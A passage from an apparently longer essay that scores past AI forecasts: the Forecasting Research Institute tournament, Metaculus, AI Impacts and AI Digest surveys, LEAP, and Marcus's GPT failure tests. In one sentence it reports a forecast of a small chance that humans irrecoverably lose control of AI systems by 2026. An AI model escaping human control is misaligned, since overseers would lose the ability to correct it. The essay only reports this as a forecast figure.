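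The recruitment notice, *participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy. Paying for accuracy works for a question about 2024 but not for one about 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the organizers tried another incentive for distant questions, giving bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and also predicted other participants' forecasts well. These bonuses give people a reason to take distant questions seriously, but they can reward someone for predicting the others' forecasts even if those forecasts are wrong.

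Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other to change its views much in four months of discussion.

The experts weren't a random sample of their fields and may have been more concerned about AI than their colleagues. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and members of that movement have long worried about AI. Readers of the 2023 announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

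### What participants expected of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Earlier accounts put the total at 59, probably because they count a question with several deadlines only once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
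| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

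For the three benchmarks, each figure is most naturally read as the chance a group gave of AI scoring at least as high as it did. On that reading, an unbiased forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions, because some results would be above expectations and some below. The experts' forecast for QuALITY, at 43.5%, was therefore hardly off, while the superforecasters' forecast for MMLU, at 7.2%, was far too low.

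The Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best high school mathematicians, was the biggest surprise. If each group is treated as a single forecaster of whether AI would reach gold level by July 2025, the superforecasters' Brier score would be (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts' would be 0.835, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Their logarithmic scores would be −3.77 and −2.45, compared with −0.69. The two Brier scores are about equally bad, but the logarithmic scores separate the groups more clearly because the experts gave the event 3.7 times as much probability.

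When forecasts are scored against only one deadline, someone who expected gold in 2027 can get the same score as someone who expected it in 2060. One remedy is the continuous ranked probability score, which treats a forecast of a year as a series of yes/no forecasts, one for each possible deadline, and averages their Brier scores. The person who said 2027 then loses points on the 2025 and 2026 deadlines but few on later ones, while the person who said 2060 also loses points on deadlines over the following decades.

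### Why the experts didn't win overall

The experts assigned higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across the 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

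This is partly because the experts' lead of 0.12 Brier points on the Olympiad question shrinks to 0.003 when averaged over 38 questions. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on some other questions. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

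In both AI and climate, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The overall tie is little help in deciding whom to believe on AI. But the AI results don't prove that the experts understood AI better. Experts who habitually expect a lot of progress in their own field would have produced the same pattern, because progress happened to be fast in AI.

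Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works very well for whether a rare disaster will occur in the next two years, but badly for AI benchmarks. The result is therefore a reason for caution about human forecasts in general, and it doesn't support the view that AI would stand still.

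The participants did have some skill. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. There was weak evidence that this median forecast beat a forecast of "no change", but no evidence that it beat a forecast that the trend would continue.

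Taking the median of many forecasts helps because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. It can't remove an error that most forecasters share, and on AI most of the participants were wrong in the same direction.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The organizers hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose long-run views to trust. If the people who forecast 2024 best were also the most worried about AI, that would be some reason to worry. So far this hasn't worked, because short-run accuracy has had little relationship to long-run views. When the institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, the correlations with their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

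This means that neither risk advocates nor their critics can claim that the best forecasters in the tournament shared their view of the risk. The test was too weak to show that the two sides are equally likely to be right, or that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions.

One weakness is the small number of AI questions. The four results in the table all depended on rapid improvement in the same kind of model, and two of them concerned mathematics. If the four questions had a correlation of 0.5, to take an illustrative figure, they would carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones, by the formula applied earlier to Kurzweil's related predictions. The accuracy scores also cover questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, which have little to do with understanding AI.

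Because luck also affects people's scores, the institute could easily miss a modest link between forecasting skill and fear of AI. If the true correlation were 0.3 and luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, the institute should expect to observe a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, that is about the smallest correlation anyone could distinguish from zero.

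The most important weakness, though, is that worried and unworried participants made similar short-run forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that people strongly concerned about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run. If one side gives an event a 25% chance and the other gives it 20%, its occurrence favors the first side by a ratio of only 1.25, which would move an undecided reader from 50% to about 56% confidence in that side. Ten such questions could change that confidence a good deal if they were independent, but AI questions seldom are.

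Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, especially on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. That would explain why participants disagreed mostly about the distant future. But someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability could also coherently expect a few ordinary years followed by a disaster. The short-run results are consistent with both explanations.

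In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts also gave lower estimates of catastrophe, a finding critics might cite. But Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was. That error counts against them, though it doesn't necessarily mean they misjudged AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to look for better questions. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned participants were domain experts. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030 and could be expected to change their minds the most. Such questions are hard to find because skeptics usually think an alarming event is unlikely, and their estimates should barely change if it doesn't happen. For example, a skeptic might put the risk at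 1% and be willing to raise it to 5% if some event occurred, but give that event only a 10% chance. To be consistent, the skeptic would have to lower the estimate to about 0.56% in the other 90% of cases, since 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.56% is about 1%.

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about machine intelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. On the logarithmic score, the superforecasters will finish 0.08 ahead of the experts if he doesn't and 2.2 behind if he does. Bostrom's judgment decides the question, but what he will count as AGI remains open.

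### The Metaculus record

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has a longer record on AI than the tournament does, and its staff graded that record in 2023. A critic had calculated a Brier score of 0.237 (lower is better) for a small subset of the site's yes/no questions about AI and called the forecasts "near chance". Metaculus replied with an analysis of all 64 such questions that had resolved, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The crowd scored 0.207. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and picking probabilities at random would score 0.33 on average.

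A score of 0.207 is a skill of 17% against the 50% baseline. The site also calculates a second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result away from 50%. That forecast scored 0.182, a skill of 27%.

The crowd's Brier score of 0.207 beats a coin flip, as Metaculus said. But if only 30% of the questions had resolved yes, for example, someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, nearly matching the crowd. Many of the questions were hard, so a mediocre score doesn't prove bad judgment. When Metaculus ran a simulation in which the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time by chance.

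The crowd did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Its continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The weighted forecast did slightly worse than the plain one, at 0.103. The crowd had been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, and pushing its forecasts further made that worse.

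Neither analysis tested whether the crowd expected too much or too little of AI. Open Philanthropy studied that separately, using questions it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 had resolved. For each resolved question, the analyst checked where the true value fell within the range forecasters had predicted. If forecasters had no bias, the true values should be spread evenly, with as many in the top tenth of the predicted range as in the bottom tenth.

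Across all 69 questions, forecasters' overestimates and underestimates were evenly balanced, but the direction of their errors differed by topic. They underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

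The analyst doubted that this was evidence, as a critic could claim, that AI improves on tests faster than it affects the world. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. Accuracy was also poor. About 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that spread probability evenly over the allowed range, but the average logarithmic score was 0.70, far below the 2.17 that Metaculus averaged on all its numerical questions.

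Both analyses are dated, since most of their questions resolved before GPT-4 or soon after it, but the pattern on benchmarks has lasted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a separate contest, held from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, underestimated progress on benchmarks by the widest margin and the Metaculus crowd did much better. In October 2026 Todd, drawing partly on a later panel, LEAP, found that superforecasters had again underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months more than experts had.

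Metaculus's newest scorecard, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

### Who is missing

These scores belong to superforecasters and specialists, not to the public figures whose records people argue about. Nobody in the tournament was trying to raise money for an AI company or sell newsletter subscriptions. Neither group neatly represents one of the three camps. Superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did, as critics tend to, but giving a result a 9% chance is different from calling it impossible. The experts included many people close to the risk advocates' circles, along with specialists in other dangers.

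Those differences could affect accuracy in either direction. Public figures have audiences that may reward boldness, and they can avoid questions on which they have no view, whereas tournament participants had to answer many questions outside their field. So although superforecasters did worse than experts on MATH, that result can't be counted against Gary Marcus or in favor of Sam Altman. The Olympiad question is unusual because two prominent people in the debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had publicly given probabilities for it before the tournament began.

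## What surveys of forecasters found

AI researchers were only a small part of the 2022 tournament. Surveys have included far more of them, along with many people who follow AI closely but don't work on it, and some of these surveys are now old enough to check against what has happened.

### AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 AI Impacts, a forecasting project run by Katja Grace, wrote to researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 352 replied. The survey covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high school history essay. For each task, respondents estimated the dates by which there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do it.

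The answers held up well at first. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, estimated that the researchers had expected AI to manage about nine of the tasks by early 2023, and judged that it had managed ten. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27. The grading was somewhat subjective, because the survey asked what was "feasible" and laboratories don't announce everything they could do. Levermore thought the true count could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

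A score of 0.19 is only slightly better than what a forecaster could have achieved by knowing just the total number of tasks AI would manage. Giving each of the 32 tasks a 31% chance, because AI would manage ten of them, would have scored 0.21. The researchers were very good at judging how much AI would achieve overall, but only modestly good at judging which tasks it would manage.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents, and this time the forecasts were poor. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander found that AI had done nine tasks earlier than the new median date and none later. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey went out. For example, the AI Pluribus beat poker champions in 2019, but the panel expected AI to reach that level in 2027. ChatGPT, released three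 months after the survey, met five more milestones that the panel had put four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as "five years off", instead of working out a date. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same distance, and not at all if they had stuck to the same date. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because "a few years off" was a good answer in 2016 and a bad one in 2022.

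The 2016 panel's median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. That late date still looked right in 2023, but by October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. This was the panel's largest error, and it emerged too late for either grader to count it.

### A year of forecasts by people worried about AI

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI progress, asked its readers and its followers on X to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, helped analyze the 421 responses. About three-quarters of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely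 bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. These respondents are the closest thing to a sample of risk advocates whose forecasts have been graded.

Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the result, so a figure near 80% in the last column indicates good calibration.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
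| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
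| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good except for a large miss on Cybench, a test of hacking ability on which some respondents had expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores. The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath slightly overstates the group's accuracy because it combines forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered after it were about 10% too high.

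Across all five benchmarks, 81% of respondents' ranges contained the result, almost exactly what good calibration requires. The OSWorld figure may be slightly off because Epoch AI revised that result upward after publishing. For revenue and public concern, 65% of ranges contained the result, so those ranges were too narrow. Fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

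Revenue was the biggest surprise. Respondents were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities but badly underestimated how much customers would pay for it. The survey's starting figure for annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was several months out of date. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected starting point.

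Respondents to the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast can't be scored. The average Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% on every question, though three questions are far too few to show much about forecasting skill. Respondents were also predicting how OpenAI would judge its own models, which is different from predicting how dangerous the models would be.

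Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The later group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, averaging 0.059 against −0.014, but a gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The result gives little support to the idea that a good year of benchmark forecasts is evidence for short timelines. It doesn't vindicate critics either, since the later group included hardly any. Because 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, the comparison is mostly between people who expected them by 2030 and people who expected them in the following decade.

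Ajeya Cotra, who has published AI forecasts since 2020 and now works at METR, a group that tests AI systems, came third of the 421. But she overestimated AI performance on every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. The usual complaint about AI forecasters is that they make the opposite errors, underestimating test results and overestimating real-world effects.

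### Forecasts graded before their deadlines

Later forecasts seem to have predicted much slower progress than occurred. In October 2026 Todd compared the forecasts of superforecasters, researchers, company leaders, the public and himself over the previous 18 months. He has a stake in the result because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. Todd joined the panel that August.

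One of the measures is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 (higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 (higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
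| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached by spring 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and only company leaders tended to overestimate it. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one.

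Todd gives two reasons for the misses. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 it wasn't clear that this would last, so many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% suggests a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

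The comparison has some weaknesses. Todd chose the measures, and most of them depend on whether the faster trend would continue, so they are closer to one question than to five. Grading end-of-year forecasts in October 2026 also makes them look too slow, because a forecast could already be shown to be too low, but it was much harder to show that one was too high. For example, if someone predicts a score of 30% by December and AI reaches 40% in June, the forecast has already failed, but if AI is at 20% in June, it's too early to tell whether the forecast was too high. Todd's own median of $225 billion for leading companies' revenue may still turn out to be an overestimate.

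This bias can't explain the gap between a forecast of 32% and a result of 94%. But it matters when forecasts and results are closer, and some results are less certain than they look. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three. If we treat the 15 problems as a sample of similar ones, a score of five is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

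*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a different objection, partly to an extrapolation that Todd had posted. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasters were still wrong about the benchmarks, which is what the questions asked about. But a forecaster who was too pessimistic about test scores may have been much closer on what AI can do at work. Revenue is the best evidence against that reading, since customers kept paying more than almost anyone predicted.

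Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are hard to judge midway through the year. In January she predicted that the longest time horizon at 50% success, then about five hours, would reach 24 hours by December. By March she had abandoned that forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and guesses that the true figure will be over 100 hours by the end of the year. But METR was running out of hard tasks, and its margin of error for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

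She had also listed ten specific achievements, five of which she thought about 80% likely by the end of the year and five about 20% likely. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had clearly managed two of the likely ones, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the year's mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could organize a child's birthday party, and it had not yet made a coherent four-minute video but seemed on track to do so. Of the unlikely ones, AI had found publishable mathematics, though perhaps it couldn't write the paper unaided, and it was still far from being able to organize a wedding.

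Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. Her probabilities don't obviously support that. If an achievement has an 80% chance of arriving between January 14 and December 31, and the same chance of arriving each week until it does, it has a 62% chance of arriving by August 13. On that assumption, she should have expected about three of the five likely achievements by then and fewer than one of the unlikely ones. About three arrived, plus a disputed one. Her mathematics forecast was too cautious, but the list as a whole was roughly on schedule.

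The same forecasts gave a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of AI systems. If neither happens by then, that would be very weak evidence against either estimate.

### How the question changes the date of AGI

No one can grade forecasts of AGI yet, but surveys show how firmly people hold them. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately asked when every occupation would be automated. Alexander reports that the median answers were 2061 and 2138, though the two questions sound nearly the same.

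Answers to the same survey question can yield different medians. Levermore gives the 2016 median as 2056, while Alexander gives it as 2061. Researchers answered with a few probabilities and years, so an analyst who wants a single curve has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgment. A difference of a few years between two surveys may therefore be due more to the analysts' choices than to anything about AI.

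*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts. Their aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert forecaster and found that all of them had come to expect AGI sooner, though it considered none of them especially reliable.

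LEAP had a problem with wording soon after it began. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average prediction for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

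A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. An analyst who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, one panelist might answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" in 2030 and that most will choose something else. That panelist gives rapid progress almost no chance of being the majority's choice. Another might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it. The institute accepted the point and rewrote the result as a forecast of the vote.

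The survey asked about votes because an institute can't pay people for accuracy on a question as vague as "how fast was progress?" without some way to settle the answer, and a later vote provides one. But even the "slow" option described AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert a full day. Anyone who expected less still had to choose "slow", so the answers don't distinguish a cautious optimist from a critic who thinks AI has stalled.

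*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, again used a panel vote but this time asked for a probability. It defined AGI as a system that beats a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier.

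The experts' date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, and it reaches 50% in about 2057.

Superforecasters gave a date of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' date. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts said 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts did. They seem to have learned from their mistakes, since they also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society more than the experts did between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

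Neither experts nor superforecasters had adjusted their forecasts enough on the question with the nearest deadline. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. Those forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

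### The Millennium Prize problems

LEAP's most striking miss so far is on mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

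Todd reports that in September 2026 AI appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That would make the wait about a year, though formal validation could take several years.

If the solution holds up, the median expert's forecast of 60% by 2040 gets a Brier score of 0.16, comfortably better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But that score doesn't reflect that the solution came 14 years early. If the experts thought a solution equally likely in each remaining year, 60% by 2040 implies about 6% in the first year. Most probably expected the chance to grow over time, which would make their first-year figure lower still. Todd's 7% by the end of 2027 was in the same range.

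Other groups did worse. Todd reports that the median date for AI solving a famous open problem of this kind was about 2054 in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. That question is stricter than the LEAP one because AI has to work independently and a journal has to publish the proof after peer review, so it could stay open long after the LEAP question is settled.

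These recorded dates are useful because memories of what people expected are already changing. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most skeptical computer science colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium problems as the time to panic. He complains that people who once doubted it now say nobody ever did. His own memory could be selective, but the survey medians support him. Very few people who recorded a date in 2024 or 2025 expected this by 2026.

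### Who answers

AI Impacts got replies from 21% of the researchers it contacted in 2016 and 17% in 2022. If the researchers who replied were the ones most interested in AI's future, the medians wouldn't represent the field. For the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the traits the organizers could check, but enthusiasm for speculating about human-level machines is harder to check.

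The Forecasting Research Institute chose its panel more deliberately. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The policy group includes staff from AI Now, which is critical of the industry, and from organizations that worry about catastrophe. Only 20 of the industry members work for the five leading companies the paper names, so the panel's forecasts are weak evidence of what those companies' employees think.

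Experts disagree a great deal about AI, but knowing their profession hardly helps to predict how much progress they expect. The institute compared four professions, including economists and industry staff, in pairs on each question where one answer clearly meant more progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The public differed more from the experts, expecting less progress on 71% of the questions.

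A group with an obvious bias can forecast better than a more representative one. AI Digest's respondents were mostly worried people who followed a newsletter, and their median forecast for FrontierMath, 40% by the end of 2025, was almost exactly right. Months later, most LEAP panelists expected less than Todd's 32% by the end of 2026. Perhaps people who expected fast progress had been watching the scores more closely. But this was only one benchmark, and the same AI Digest respondents missed the revenue figure by almost half.

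The surveys also share people. Todd graded LEAP forecasts that included his own, Epoch AI has staff on the LEAP panel, and Cotra was one of AI Digest's best forecasters before she joined METR, whose measurements settle several of the questions. None of this suggests anyone adjusted a result, but when two of these surveys agree, it may be partly because the people involved read the same charts and each other's posts.

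## Tests and bets set in advance

The best-known critics and enthusiasts rarely answer surveys, in which someone else picks the events to predict. But several have proposed their own tests, such as a question they predicted no language model would ever answer, and a few have bet money on the result.

### Marcus's failure lists

In January 2020 Marcus tried simple prompts on GPT-2 and published the results in The Gradient as *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. The model wrote fluently, but when Marcus described putting one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24. It also continued "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". It scored about 20.6% on his own small benchmark. Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment on whether a system could learn to reason from text alone, with no built-in knowledge of grammar, objects or causes. He concluded that the experiment had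 failed so far and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, a few months later. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote a second list that August. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so an acquaintance ran their prompts. Marcus and Davis (2020) wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, that the model had a poor grasp of reality. In one example, the prompt described a thirsty person adding a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinking it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

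The complete results are more mixed than those in the article. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157 runs, which Marcus and Davis judged to be 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. These totals don't show how often GPT-3 failed in general, because the two had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on GPT-3, and dropped the ones the game handled well. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and warned other researchers against using the collection to measure progress.

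The blogger Scott Alexander did something close to that in June 2022, in *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022). He gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also gave it six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and it scored 4.5. He argued that each of Marcus's examples tends to stop working within a year or two, when the next model arrives.

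One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained the new model on the published failures. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) had raised this suspicion three months earlier, because a question about absurd correlations that had once produced inventive explanations now produced the same sensible sentence every time. To check for such training, Alexander paired each of the GPT-2 prompts with a similar one of his own, and found no sign that OpenAI had patched the answers to the originals.

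Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the prompts the older model got wrong is harder to answer. Such a test can detect improvement but not backsliding. Suppose a model answers each question correctly half the time, at random. Retested on six questions it had just failed, it would get about three right without having changed, and at least four right about a third of the time. Alexander's 4.5 out of 6 is therefore weak evidence.

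His result on the GPT-2 prompts is much stronger. If GPT-2 had a 20.6% chance of getting each prompt right, as on Marcus's benchmark, a second attempt at nine failures would fix about two of them, and would fix five or more only about 2% of the time. These numbers fit Marcus's own view in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, where he accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but wasn't sure that the newer version was better than GPT-3. When Davis reran the full set of questions from the Technology Review article, he found fewer absurd answers, some corrected ones and some new mistakes.

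Marcus mainly replied that OpenAI had fixed some examples but not the general problems, such as poor reasoning about physical objects or what people would do. He thought those problems would remain as long as the models lacked an internal model of the world. He offered to bet Alexander that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find "lots of examples of failures" within a day.

That bet would have been very hard for Marcus to lose. If GPT-4 made mistakes on only 1% of such questions, 300 prompts would still produce about three mistakes. Alexander claimed that failures were becoming rarer, and a bet on whether any could be found wouldn't have tested that. The psychologist Steven Pinker took an even safer position. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he doubted that larger models would avoid these blunders, but added that avoiding them wouldn't show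 that the models were approaching AGI. But then failure on the prompts can't be strong evidence against AGI.

Alexander was right about the examples. Marcus's claim about the underlying fault is harder to grade because he didn't state a failure rate or a date. Besides using more text and computing power, developers trained later models on human ratings and on long problems with checkable answers, so the models' success doesn't prove that size alone would have been enough.

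### The octopus and the table

Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made a more theoretical argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually involves something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on words cannot learn that relation because it isn't in the data.

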